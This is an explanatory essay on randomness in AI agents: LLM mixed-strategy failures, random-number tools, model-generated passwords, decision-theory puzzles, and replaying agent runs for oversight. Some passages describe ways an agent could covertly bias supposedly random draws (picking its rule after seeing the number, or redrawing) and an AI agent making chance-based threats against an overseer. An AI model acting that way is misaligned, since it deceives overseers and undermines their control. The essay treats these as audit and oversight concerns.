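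Mina lost at matching pennies by alternating heads and tails, and *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports the same failure in language models. Four older models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves. The smallest, Llama 3 8B, drifted towards a single action. The three larger ones came close to 50/50 by alternating, and in some games with the temperature at zero, one player won every round even though both had played each action equally often. No model came near the equilibrium in any of 12 randomly generated games whose only equilibrium is a mixed one.

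Asking for many answers in one reply has a similar drawback. Yang and Zhang found that when a model gives two answers, the second tends to compensate for the first. Over ten answers, the average comes closer to the stated probability, but the totals vary too little from one reply to the next. In an audit, a supplier whose invoice the agent had just checked could often assume that the agent would skip the next one.

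### Giving the model a random number

Foster then repeated the task with a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models could decide whether to use it and how to turn the number into a choice. They used it in nearly every decision. Most followed the obvious rule, which for a probability of 30% is to choose the named letter if the number is below 0.3.

The average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. That is about what chance alone would produce, since even a perfect program would miss by about 2.5 points over the 120 trials each commercial model got, and by 1.3 over the 480 trials the others got. The models could evidently follow the probabilities once they had a random number.

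The tool's numbers came from a pseudorandom generator whose seed Foster kept from the models, and Foster later replayed every draw to check the records. An overseer could do the same, but would also have to check how the model used each number, because the model could still influence the result in two ways. It could choose its rule after seeing the number. In a 50/50 choice between J and F, for example, 0.3 gives J under the rule "J below 0.5" but F under the rule "J from 0.5 up". The model could also discard an unfavourable number and request another, since Foster allowed up to four draws per decision.

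There is little sign that any model took advantage of this. Only Qwen and Nemotron drew more than once for a decision, and they did so in fewer than 50 decisions combined. Gemma used both rules in the 50/50 case, but its choices still came out at 48.5%. A program that applied a fixed rule to the draw would close both loopholes.

### Choosing the probabilities and deciding to use the tool

In the stated-probability task, the models were given the odds to aim for. In Foster's second experiment, they also had to work out the odds, playing matching pennies with unequal prizes. Calling the actions heads and tails, the prizes in one version are as follows, with the matching player's first in each cell.

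| | Other player shows heads | Other player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matching player shows heads | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Matching player shows tails | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, the matching player shows each side half the time, even though the $80 prize tempts her to show heads, because this gives her opponent an average of $15 whichever side he picks. He shows heads only one time in eight, which gives her an average of $18.75 whichever side she picks. Foster also used versions in which the largest prize was $40 or $20. The matching player still shows each side half the time in both, while her opponent shows heads one time in four when the prize is $40 and one time in two when it is $20.

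Without the tool, the six models in the matching role chose heads in 95% to 99.7% of replies when the prize was $80. In an earlier experiment with the same payoff ratios, 96% of human players also chose heads. An opponent who expects this can always show tails and collect almost $20 on average instead of $15.

In all 48 replies that Foster read from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku, the model calculated an equilibrium mix, nearly always correctly, before choosing one action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose the equivalent of heads.

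That reasoning is sound for a single decision against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, because heads and tails earn the same. But a company may run the same model thousands of times, and an opponent who has seen it choose heads elsewhere can expect heads again. Foster's prompt described a one-time choice against a stranger and did not tell the models to randomise, so the experiment may understate how well they would randomise with clearer instructions.

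The same habit would make it hard for the two identical copies to split the northern and southern regions between them. When the game's prizes made heads and tails equally attractive, Gemma in the matching role chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Two copies with the same prompt would therefore always have chosen the same action, whereas with the tool their choices matched only half the time.

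When the models had the tool, their results in the game depended on whether they used it. The table shows how often they did in the versions with a prize of $40 or $80. It also shows how much an opponent could gain over the equilibrium winnings, averaged over all versions and both roles. To measure this gain, Foster chose the opponent's best action using half of the replies to each prompt and tested it on the other half. For the commercial models, each choice was based on only five replies.

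| Model | Error with stated probabilities, without and with the tool (points) | Used the tool in the game | Opponent's gain, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8, 2.1 | 99% | 25.8%, −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7, 2.7 | 85% | 23.6%, 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5, 3.0 | 62% | 15.9%, 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6, 0.9 | 7% | 24.1%, 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4, 1.4 | 62% | 21.5%, 3.9% |
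| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7, 1.0 | 94% | 56.2%, 13.7% |

An informed opponent could still gain about 4% to 14% against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron. The gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. Luna's result may only reflect its smaller number of trials, since the estimated gain against it was almost the same as against Qwen.

Gemma's main problem was that it often didn't use the tool. It drew a number in 98% of decisions when heads and tails were equally attractive, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. It seems to have used the tool to break ties, and to have treated the choice as having a right answer when one prize was larger.

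Nemotron used the tool in 94% of these decisions, but often with the wrong odds. As the opponent in the $80 version, it showed heads 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. A matching player who always showed heads would then win about $31 a game instead of $18.75. This mistake accounts for most of the 13.7%.

Lingyu Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, also tested whether models would use a random choice made for them. In the game, each player has seven horses, ranked by speed, and races one unused horse in each round. The faster horse wins the point. Racing the horses in random order is an equilibrium strategy. Before every round, the system offered each model a random horse. The two weaker models mostly ignored the offer, whatever the instructions. One of them tended to race its fastest horses early. If a player races them strictly from fastest to slowest, an opponent can sacrifice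 their slowest horse in the first round and win the other six rounds.

The three stronger models accepted the random horse more often when the prompt told them that random play was an equilibrium. Against weaker opponents, they tended to abandon random play and exploit the opponents' patterns. That can be a good decision, since the equilibrium only guarantees an even result on average, but it also makes the stronger model predictable. The study is small, with ten tournaments for each pair of models, and the models date from early 2025.

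Foster advises telling the agent which probabilities to use whenever somebody knows them, and supplying the tool. The company knows that it wants to audit 1 invoice in 20, and ARMOR calculated the odds for each checkpoint before making a draw. Giving an agent a random number tool, describing the opponent and leaving the rest to its judgement would be riskier. None of Foster's six models is among the most capable now available, so stronger ones might choose better odds. But in tests by Gu and colleagues, larger models failed as clearly as small ones to act according to set probabilities.

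### Passwords

People may not realise that making up a password involves a random draw when an agent does it for them. In *Vibe Password Generation*, a study published in February 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. They got only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times.

A typical password had 16 characters, apparently from a set of 70 letters, digits and symbols. If each character were equally likely, it would have 16 × log₂ 70, or about 98 bits of entropy. Irregular counted how often each character appeared in each position and estimated the actual entropy at about 27 bits, equivalent to about 134 million equally likely passwords. For a 20-character password from GPT-5.2, the researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. They estimated about 20 bits,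 equivalent to about a million passwords, whereas equally likely characters would give more than 120 bits. An ordinary computer can try a million passwords in seconds if nothing limits the number of guesses.

Even 27 bits is an overestimate. It adds up the entropy at each position as though the model chose each character independently, but the characters tend to come in familiar sequences. The sample has only about 1.5 bits of min-entropy, a stricter measure, because guessing the most common password would have been right 36% of the time. Two people who each asked for a password would have had about a 13% chance of getting the same one.

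Nobody would notice this from one password. Popular strength checkers rated one of Claude's passwords at about 100 bits of entropy because it mixed capitals, digits and symbols and contained no words. Raising the temperature didn't help much. At 1.0, the highest setting available for Claude, its most common password still came up twice in ten attempts.

The operating system's random number generator solves the problem because its output does not depend on the model's biases. A short program can request a random byte, a number from 0 to 255, and discard it if it is 210 or higher. Dividing the remaining values by 70 gives each remainder from 0 to 69 three times, so each of the 70 characters is equally likely. Sixteen characters chosen this way have the full 98 bits of entropy. An attacker with an exact copy of the model and the program's code would learn nothing about the password from them.

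Coding agents can run such a program with a single command, but Irregular found that they do not always do so. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually used the system generator when asked to "generate" a password, but not when asked to "suggest" one. Agents that set up a database sometimes wrote a password into its configuration file even though nobody had mentioned passwords. Irregular searched the software site GitHub for fragments typical of Claude's and Gemini's passwords and found dozens of matches. The researchers recommend telling agents to use a proper generator, but they put more weight on technical controls that block or replace a model's own passwords.

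### Seeds that a model makes itself

Some researchers want models to randomise without an outside generator. *String Seed of Thought*, by Misaki and Akiba, tells the model to write a random-looking string and then calculate its choice from that string. This can work better than asking for the choice directly, because each character adds a little uncertainty and arithmetic on the whole string can combine it, much as a hardware generator combines weakly random physical bits into more random ones.

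But the strings contain repeated patterns, so the choices remain biased. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a longer series of calculations to reduce the bias, and reports more accurate results on tasks such as placing the right answer in a multiple-choice question. It argues for doing without tools on the grounds that a model that needs one for a simple draw "has merely memorized the vocabulary of probability". That may matter to someone studying what models understand, but a company that wants an unpredictable audit can supply the tool.

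Accurate frequencies would also not be enough against an opponent who can use the same model, because the opponent could run the same prompt thousands of times and learn which strings the model tends to write. If the model wrote its seeds the way Claude Opus 4.6 wrote passwords, the opponent could predict the seed, and every choice calculated from it, in 36% of runs.

Gu and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested are fairly good at the arithmetic of sampling but lack a good random number to start from. Given a random number, they can convert it into a draw from another common distribution. Given a seed and the code of a simple pseudorandom generator, they can work through its steps in their reasoning, though this is too slow for regular use and fails when the calculation gets complicated.

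An agent that writes its own sampling code could also produce predictable samples. Programmers often set a generator's seed to a fixed number, such as 42, so they can reproduce their results. If an agent did the same when choosing 50 invoices to audit from a list of 1,000 each month, it would pick the same positions on the list every time.

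## Whether unpredictability helps or harms trust and commitment

A supplier tries to predict the audit so that he can cheat, but other people may have better reasons for predicting what an agent will do. For example, someone deciding whether to lend an agent money may refuse the loan if they can't predict what it will do. Philosophers and game theorists have studied this problem using imaginary predictors who can foresee a person's decision but perhaps not the result of a coin toss.

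### Newcomb's problem with a coin

The physicist William Newcomb invented a puzzle about prediction that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. Box 1 contains $1,000. Box 2 contains $1 million if the being predicted that you would take only Box 2, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The being has already made its prediction, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking Box 2 alone, whatever Box 2 contains. Yet nearly everyone who takes only Box 2 leaves with $1 million, and nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000.

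Some readers of the puzzle have proposed beating the being with a random number generator. Suppose an agent takes only Box 2 with probability 0.51 and both boxes with probability 0.49. If the being has to guess one way or the other and can't foresee the draw, it does best to guess that the agent will take one box, so it puts in the million. The agent then receives an average of

0.51 × $1,000,000 + 0.49 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,490,

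which is $490 more than it would get by always taking one box. A more cautious version tosses two coins and takes both boxes only if both land tails, for a gain of $250. The gain is always $1,000 times the chance of taking both boxes, so it approaches $500 as the odds approach even. It stays the same if the being makes random mistakes, because the mistakes cost the agent just as much when it always takes one box.

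This scheme needs a hardware source of randomness, because a secret seed, which was enough against suppliers, fails against a being that can read the agent's program. Such a being could also read the seed, run the generator forward and leave Box 2 empty whenever the agent was going to take both boxes. The agent's average would fall to 0.51 × $1,000,000 + 0.49 × $1,000, or $510,490. If the agent instead draws from thermal noise or a quantum measurement, the number does not yet exist when the being decides whether to fill Box 2.

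Even hardware helps only if the being treats a 51% chance as though it were a certainty. Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, considers a being that fills Box 2 with the same probability p that the agent will take only that box. The average payoff is then

1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p),

which is highest when p is 1. At p = 0.51 it comes to $510,490 again, exactly what the agent would get if the being had foreseen the draw. The being could follow this rule without calculating any probabilities. It could run one copy of the agent, let the copy make its own hardware draw, and fill the box according to what the copy did. Aaronson thinks that any predictor this good must in effect contain a copy of you. You can't tell whether you are the copy, so you should take one box.

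Randomising pays less in Nozick's original version, where the being leaves Box 2 empty if it predicts that you will randomise. The agent with the 0.51 scheme then averages only $490. Some people have objected that a being that needs such a rule can't be as good a predictor as the puzzle assumes. Others have replied that using quantum hardware against a perfect predictor just changes the puzzle. Either way, the best choice depends on how the being treats random draws it can't predict.

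A lender can adopt Nozick's rule too by refusing to deal with any agent that leaves its behaviour to chance. An agent would then lose by using its random source, but not by having one, as long as the lender could tell that the agent wouldn't use it.

### Dicing with Death

Randomising can gain the agent at most $500 in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Arif Ahmed described a case in which the agent's life is at stake in *Dicing with Death* (2014). Lu (2018) reproduces and then disputes his argument in *On Dicing with Death*. Death tells you he has an appointment with you tomorrow in either Aleppo or Damascus. He chose the city long ago by predicting where you would be, and you will survive only if you are in the other one. A merchant offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin that will decide where you go. Death can foresee whether you will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land.

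If you choose a city yourself, you will almost certainly die, while the coin gives you an even chance. Yet causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it would bring about, never recommends the coin. Suppose survival is worth 10 and the fee for the coin is 1. Nothing you do now can change where Death will be. If x is the probability that he will be in Damascus, going to Aleppo is worth 10x and staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − x). These values add to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, while the coin is worth 5 − 1 = 4. One of the cities therefore always looks better than the coin, however small the fee.

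Evidential decision theory instead judges an act by what you should expect to happen if you learned that you had chosen it. Staying in Damascus would be strong evidence that Death will be there, so staying is worth almost nothing, and the coin is by far the best option. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false.

Schwarz (2017) replies in *Dicing with death*, a blog post named after Ahmed's paper, that the causal theory doesn't tell you to pick a city either. If you lean towards Damascus, you have reason to think that Death will be there, so Aleppo looks better. If you lean towards Aleppo, Damascus looks better. You end up exactly undecided, and something other than reasoning has to break the tie. Schwarz borrows William Harper's phrase for this: you "will have reasoned [yourself] into becoming a chance device". If Death can't foresee how the tie will break, you have an even chance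 of survival without paying the merchant, and the causal theory does better than its rival.

The case is harder when Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin. Staying undecided is then fatal, and Schwarz finds that no option is stable, not even buying the coin. If you were certain to buy it, you would expect Death to have guessed blindly, so you would prefer to go straight to Aleppo and keep the fee. To make this more vivid, Schwarz supposes that the merchant charges you both your arms. He suggests that the causal theory may not recommend any option here, or may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. Buying the coin comes out best on the measure he considers.

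Lu doubts that this case is possible. Death might have studied your past behaviour, but you have never faced this choice before. He might simulate your reasoning, but the simulation would end without a decision, just as your own reasoning does. Both doubts are weaker when the agent is a program. Software without a random source has to break ties by some fixed rule, such as taking the first option on the list, and anyone with a copy can run it to see which option it takes. Such an agent could have good reason to buy a random draw from an outside source.

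Lu also argues that refusing the coin would be right even if the case were possible, and compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. You have a gadget that randomises the direction of your kick but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper reads your movements as you run up, you should use it. If he guesses when you walk onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget would only give you a scar, and that Death is like this second goalkeeper.

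But if the second goalkeeper really saves 99% of ordinary shots and can't foresee what the gadget will do, players who use it will score about half the time, compared with once in a hundred shots for players who don't. Lu accepts that people who follow the causal theory would do badly against Death, but blames their situation. That may be a fair defence of someone already in Damascus, but a company deciding which kind of agent to send there would probably care more about how many survive.

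*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) proposes functional decision theory, which comes closer to the company's point of view. An agent that follows it chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, counting the effects on anyone who has predicted that output. A procedure that outputs "Damascus" also sends Death there, so the coin is worth buying by this standard.

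### Being unpredictable without a coin

The coin protects you from Death because Death can't foresee your choice, not because the choice is random. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that you would be just as happy to go to Aleppo for certain if Death couldn't foresee it. You accept uncertainty about your own action only because you have no other way to make Death uncertain about it.

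The protection may also end when the coin lands, because you then know where you are going. If Death can read your mind at that point and still change his plans, you will want to toss again. An AI agent that draws a random number and stores it for an hour before acting has the same problem, because anyone who can read its memory has an hour to respond.

Private information can replace a coin flip. Zollman gives an example adapted from a 1949 poker paper by Richard Bellman and David Blackwell. Two players each put $1 in the pot and receive a card with a number between 0 and 1. The first player sees both cards, but the second sees only his own. The first player can bet $2 or not bet. If he bets, the second player can match the bet or give up the pot. The higher card wins unless the second player gives up.

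If the face-up card is 0.8, the first player should bet whenever his card is higher and bluff with one in eight of his losing cards. A third of his bets are then bluffs, so the second player does equally well by matching or giving up. The first player could decide at random whether to bluff with each losing card, but he does just as well by always bluffing when his card is below 0.1 and never bluffing when it is between 0.1 and 0.8.

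The player makes no random choice of his own under this rule, and his opponent can know the rule without being able to tell which bets are bluffs. Anyone who sees the hidden card afterwards can check whether he followed it. An AI agent could use private facts in the same way if its opponent could predict them no better than a shuffled card. If the opponent is a supplier, for example, the amounts on his own invoices would be a poor substitute for a secret seed, because he knows a good deal about them.

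### Paying to simulate a robot

Death and Newcomb's being can predict people without paying to do so, and those people would prefer to be harder to predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a situation in which prediction costs money and both sides might gain from it. Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000, which he can use to make a $40,000 profit. A robot will act for him. If it cooperates, Alice gets her money back and they split the profit, but if it defects, it steals the loan. Alice can also walk out. The table shows their gains in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

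| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts Bob | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Once Alice has handed over the money, Bob gains more if the robot defects. She knows this and walks out, so they each miss out on a $20,000 gain.

Suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to analyse the robot before she decides. Kovařík and colleagues call this simulation and distinguish two kinds by whether she can predict the robot's source of randomness. If the robot uses a pseudorandom generator and carries the seed, she can run an exact copy and see what the robot will do. If it will draw from a hardware source when it acts, she can learn only the probability of each action.

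As with the guard's patrols, knowing the odds is much less useful than knowing the result of the draw. The timing of the draw also matters. If Bob makes the draw himself and then sends a robot that can only defect, either kind of simulation shows that the robot will defect.

### What happens when Alice can see the move

If Alice can simulate Bob's robot and see the move it will actually make, both players can gain, but not by cooperating every time. If Bob always sent a cooperative robot, Alice would stop paying for simulations and trust him blindly, and he could then send one that steals.

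In equilibrium, both therefore randomize. Bob sends a defecting robot 2% of the time. At that rate, Alice is indifferent between trusting blindly and simulating, because blind trust saves her $2,000 but costs her $100,000 if the robot defects. She trusts blindly 20% of the time and simulates the other 80%. This makes Bob indifferent too, because a cooperative robot earns him a sure $20,000, while a defecting one earns him $100,000 if she trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates it. On average, Alice gains $17,600 after paying for the simulations, and Bob gains $20,000.

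### What happens when she can see only the odds

Suppose instead that the robot has a hardware source and the simulation reveals only its probability of cooperating, p. Trusting it is then worth, in thousands of dollars,

20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100

to Alice. This is at least zero when p is 100/120 or more, or about 83.3%. Bob has no reason to send a robot that cooperates more often than that. One that cooperates exactly that often earns him about $33,300 on average whenever Alice trusts it, compared with $20,000 for one that always cooperates.

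Alice would need p to be at least 102/120, or 85%, to recover the cost of the simulation. But she has already spent the $2,000 by the time she sees p, so it no longer affects her decision. Bob knows this and goes down to 83.3%. (If Alice refused to trust a robot that left her with exactly nothing, he could add a tiny fraction of a percentage point, which still wouldn't cover her costs.)

Simulation would therefore always leave Alice about $2,000 worse off, so she doesn't buy it. Since she won't simulate the robot, Bob does best to send one that always steals, so she walks out and both are back at zero. Having a random source that nobody can predict costs Bob $20,000 here, because it lets him shift the odds slightly against Alice, and she knows that he would.

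### Trusting Bob a little

Cooperation can return if Alice has a third option. Suppose she can do business in a place with higher taxes but safer banks. Under this partial trust, each of them gets only $10,000 if the robot cooperates, but the robot can steal only $25,000 if it defects. The robot can't tell whether she has chosen full or partial trust.

When Alice learns p, she now compares full trust, worth 120p − 100, with partial trust, worth 10p − 25(1 − p), or 35p − 25. Full trust is at least as good when

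120p − 100 ≥ 35p − 25,

which means that p must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. (Kovařík and colleagues print 88.3% for this threshold and 83.5% for the earlier one.) At 88.2%, full trust earns Bob an average of about $29,400. If he went any lower, Alice would switch to partial trust and his average would drop to about $11,800, so he stops there. Alice averages about $5,900 from trusting this robot fully, which is more than the simulation costs.

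Bob still has to cheat occasionally, or Alice would have no reason to simulate. At a price of $2,000, the game has an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and one that always steals the other 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust. When she simulates, she trusts the first robot fully and walks out on the second. The next table compares Alice's and Bob's average gains, in thousands of dollars, in the best equilibrium of each version.

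| What Alice can learn for $2,000 | She can trust or walk out | She can also trust partially |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation available | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The robot's odds | 0, 0 | 3.4, 17.2 |
| The robot's actual move | 17.6, 20 | 17.6, 20 |

Alice and Bob both still do better when the simulation shows the robot's move than when it shows the odds. The arrangement based on odds is also more fragile, because it stops being worthwhile for Alice once a simulation costs more than about $4,760. Bob therefore has a reason to make his robot easy to inspect. The two may still not cooperate, because walking out remains an equilibrium in every version.

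This result depends on the robot not knowing Alice's choice. If it could see how far she trusted it, Bob could program it to steal whenever she chose partial trust. Partial trust would then be worthless to her, and he could again lower cooperation under full trust to 83.3%. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot sees the other player's choice before it acts, learning only the odds creates no equilibrium that is better for both players (assuming the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both). The proof would apply to many AI agents, which often act after reading what the other side has done.

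They also found that learning the odds can help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. Suppose Alice and Bob must both choose the same deal out of two, but they prefer different ones. Bob can mostly send a robot set up to choose Alice's favourite and sometimes send one set up to choose his own, and Alice can occasionally pay to see which robot is coming. Determining whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so there is no simple general test.

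All these results assume that Alice learns the exact odds for a fixed price. If she had to estimate them by running the robot many times, Bob might be able to go slightly below the threshold without her noticing. Kovařík and colleagues leave that case for future work.

### When seeing less is better

In the loan examples, both players do at least as well when Alice can see the robot's move as when she can see only its odds. That changes if some of Bob's draws must stay secret from her. Suppose that after a successful deal he keeps his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice can predict every draw he makes, she can predict the password and empty the account. Bob foresees this and refuses the deal. If she can see only the odds, she learns only that he will choose a password at random.

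Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to prove that in some games both players can gain from simulation that reveals the odds of each move, but not from simulation that reveals the moves themselves. They start from the partial-trust game, add the password, and let Bob refuse to take part. When Alice can buy simulation that reveals Bob's moves, the only equilibrium is for him to refuse, which leaves both of them worse off than if she had walked out. Being able to predict Bob fully can therefore harm Alice, even if she would promise not to do it.

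Bob may be able to avoid this choice by letting Alice see the seed that determines whether the robot cooperates, and generating the password from a hardware source that she can't see. She could then fully predict the robot's decision, as she needs to for the loan, without being able to open the account. The company in the audit example needed separate audit and encryption seeds for much the same reason. Alice would have to confirm that the robot really uses the visible seed when it decides whether to steal.

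### Threats that leave something to chance

Bob wanted Alice to believe that his robot was fairly safe. Chance can also help someone making a threat convince others that they are dangerous. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter on threats that leave something to chance.

One of his illustrations is a rowing boat with two people in it, one of whom won't row. If the other threatens to capsize the boat and drown them both, the threat isn't believable, because he would be killing himself to punish laziness. But he can start rocking the boat. If each lurch has a 2% chance of tipping it over, ten lurches carry a risk of about 18%. This threat can be believable even if he clearly doesn't want to drown, because the person refusing to row only has to believe that he can't fully control the boat.

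The risk need not be large. Suppose the idle passenger counts drowning as a loss of 100 and rowing as a loss of 10. He should row if his risk of drowning when he refuses is above 10%, and six lurches are enough to reach that. Threatening to capsize the boat with certainty would be excessive even if he believed it, and much worse for both of them if the threat failed.

Schelling was mainly interested in nuclear war. Western troops in Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet invasion, but their presence made it more likely that an invasion would grow into a nuclear war that neither side wanted. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war could still deter an attack this way. It did not need a random number generator, because accidents, confusion and bad judgement under pressure made the outcome uncertain enough.

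An AI agent could make such a threat credibly with a pseudorandom generator only if it couldn't read the generator's seed. If it could see that the next ten draws were safe, it could act on the threat without any danger, and an opponent who knew this would ignore it. A hardware draw doesn't have this weakness, because even the agent can't know the result in advance.

The threat is also weaker if an overseer can reliably cancel the agent's action in time, because that removes the risk that made the threat work. A company that wants to keep that power over its agent should therefore not expect such threats to be credible, and it has good reason to forbid them anyway.

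### Why a promised probability has to be checked

Someone who promises to act at random is often tempted to cheat. Zollman gives the example of an acquaintance who offers you two cookies of different sizes. The acquaintance will think you greedy if you take the large one and falsely modest if you take the small one, but will approve if you toss a coin. The best plan, if you can get away with it, is to toss the coin and take the large cookie whatever the result.

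Scientists can face the same temptation. A researcher might randomise which patients receive a new drug mainly to convince a sceptic who suspects her of giving it to the healthiest ones. If she thinks another assignment would be better and could pass it off as random, she has a reason to do so. She could also compare several methods that look neutral, such as alternating or pairing patients, and use the one that favours the drug. Zollman suggests that the researcher and the sceptic would both gain if scientists settled on one method, since any departure from it would then arouse suspicion.

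The same problem affects a leader who commits to a mixed strategy, as in the small game Pita and colleagues used to explain the airport patrols. The leader does well by promising to choose between A and B with a coin toss, because the follower then plays D. But once the follower plays D, the leader gets 4 from A and only 3 from B, so she would like to announce the toss and then always play A. If the follower suspects this, he will switch to C, and her payoff will fall back to 2.

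A single result seldom exposes such cheating. Suppose the company tells its suppliers that it audits 1 invoice in 20, but saves money by auditing none. A supplier who sends 20 invoices without being audited can't conclude much, because an honest company would audit none of them about 36% of the time. After 100 invoices, that chance falls to about 0.6%, and he may decide that the threat is empty. If suppliers got used to such bluffs, an honest company would pay for audits that no longer deterred anyone.

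Committed seeds and verifiable random functions solve much of this problem by letting outsiders confirm which invoices the draw selected, but they don't show that anyone carried out the audits. The company would also have to let an outsider see the completed audits, or have someone the suppliers trust do them.

Checking the draw afterwards is enough for an audit, but Alice needs to see the robot's draw before she lends the money. If a robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time steals her $100,000, proof that the theft was one of the permitted 11.8% would show that Bob had kept his word, but Alice would still have lost her money.

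## Whether a run can be replayed, and at what cost

If Bob's robot steals the loan, one way for him to show that the theft was permitted is to rerun the robot from its recorded inputs and seed and let Alice watch it steal again. But a language model can answer the same prompt differently on a second run, even with the same seed or a sampler that uses no randomness. Engineers now know why this happens, and preventing it has come to take much less computation since 2025.

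An overseer might replay a run to reconstruct an incident, for example to find where an agent accepted a forged invoice. She might also replay it to check that an output came from the intended model. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) points out that a digital signature can't show this, because an agent can run a cheaper or tampered model and sign the result as usual. The most demanding use of replay is to find out what the agent would have done if one of its inputs had been different.

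### Changing an input but keeping the draw

Suppose an agent approves a certain kind of invoice with probability 0.6, but with probability 0.5 if the supplier's bank account is abroad. An overseer who suspects that the account matters runs the agent on both versions of each invoice. If the agent draws a new random number every time, its two decisions differ with probability

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

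That tells her very little, because two runs on the same domestic version would differ 48% of the time anyway.

Now suppose both runs use the same random number between 0 and 1, and the agent approves if the number is below its approval probability. The decisions then differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6. This happens for 10% of invoices, and those are the ones the change affects. With this technique, called common random numbers, the overseer needs only 225 pairs of runs to estimate the 10-point gap with a standard error of 2 points, compared with about 1,225 pairs with separate draws.

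For a single disputed invoice, the recorded draw can show whether the account's location affected the decision. With a draw of 0.55, the agent would have rejected the invoice if the account had been abroad. With a draw of 0.31, it would have approved the invoice either way.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) examines how far this works for agents that take many steps. A difficulty appears when there are more than two options. Suppose the change moves some probability from "approve" to "defer" and leaves "audit" at 0.3. The options then cover these stretches of the range from 0 to 1.

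| | Approve | Audit | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original invoice | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Changed invoice | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 |

Only 10% of decisions need to change, but 20% do when the random number is shared. For instance, a draw of 0.75 changes "audit" to "defer" only because the boundary between them has moved. The problem can be far worse with a language model's vocabulary. In one of Mahale's artificial examples with 100,000 tokens, a shared random number produced the same token 0.4% of the time, although 82% was possible.

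The overseer can reach the best possible figure by replaying the original run alongside the changed one and comparing their probabilities at each step. If the original choice has become less likely, she keeps it with a probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one. Here she would keep an original "approve" four times in five and otherwise switch to "defer", and she would never change an original "audit" or "defer". This takes one extra pass through the model for each token. Reusing the separate noise that vLLM adds to each token's score is a compromise that needs less computation and would change about 13% of decisions in this example.

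Each step also has to get the same draw in the replay as in the original run. If an agent takes its numbers from one long sequence, and the changed invoice makes it write a longer explanation in its first step, every later step gets a different number. Mahale therefore proposes computing each draw from the run's identifier and the step's position, and describes this as "free at design time and impossible to add afterwards".

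### Finding the step that mattered

Reusing draws can also help an investigator work out which step of a run led to a bad result. Mahale illustrates this with an agent that takes four steps. One fetches a record, which is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The last step follows the record 90% of the time and does the reverse otherwise. The other two steps have no effect. The final score is the average of the record and the last action, counting favourable as 1 and unfavourable as 0.

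Suppose the record was favourable, the last step followed it, and the score was 1. If the investigator reruns the agent from the fetching step with new draws, the average score falls to 0.5. But if she reruns it from the useless step just before, the agent also fetches a new record and the average again falls to 0.5, so the useless step looks as important as the fetching step, which decided the outcome. If she instead redraws only the step she is investigating and reuses the recorded draws for the rest, the useless step has an effect of exactly zero.

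A step that matters can also have an effect of zero. In one run in ten, the recorded draw makes the last step do the opposite of what the record indicates. In those runs, the score is 0.5 whichever record the agent fetches, because the two halves of the average cancel out. An investigator who has the recorded draw can recognise such a run.

An investigator learns nothing by resampling a step where the agent always does the same thing. To test agents built to act without randomness, she has to change the input or force a different action and see what follows.

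### The same seed and a different answer

A recorded seed fixes the random number but not the probabilities it selects from. Computing those probabilities takes an enormous number of additions, and the computer rounds as it goes, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

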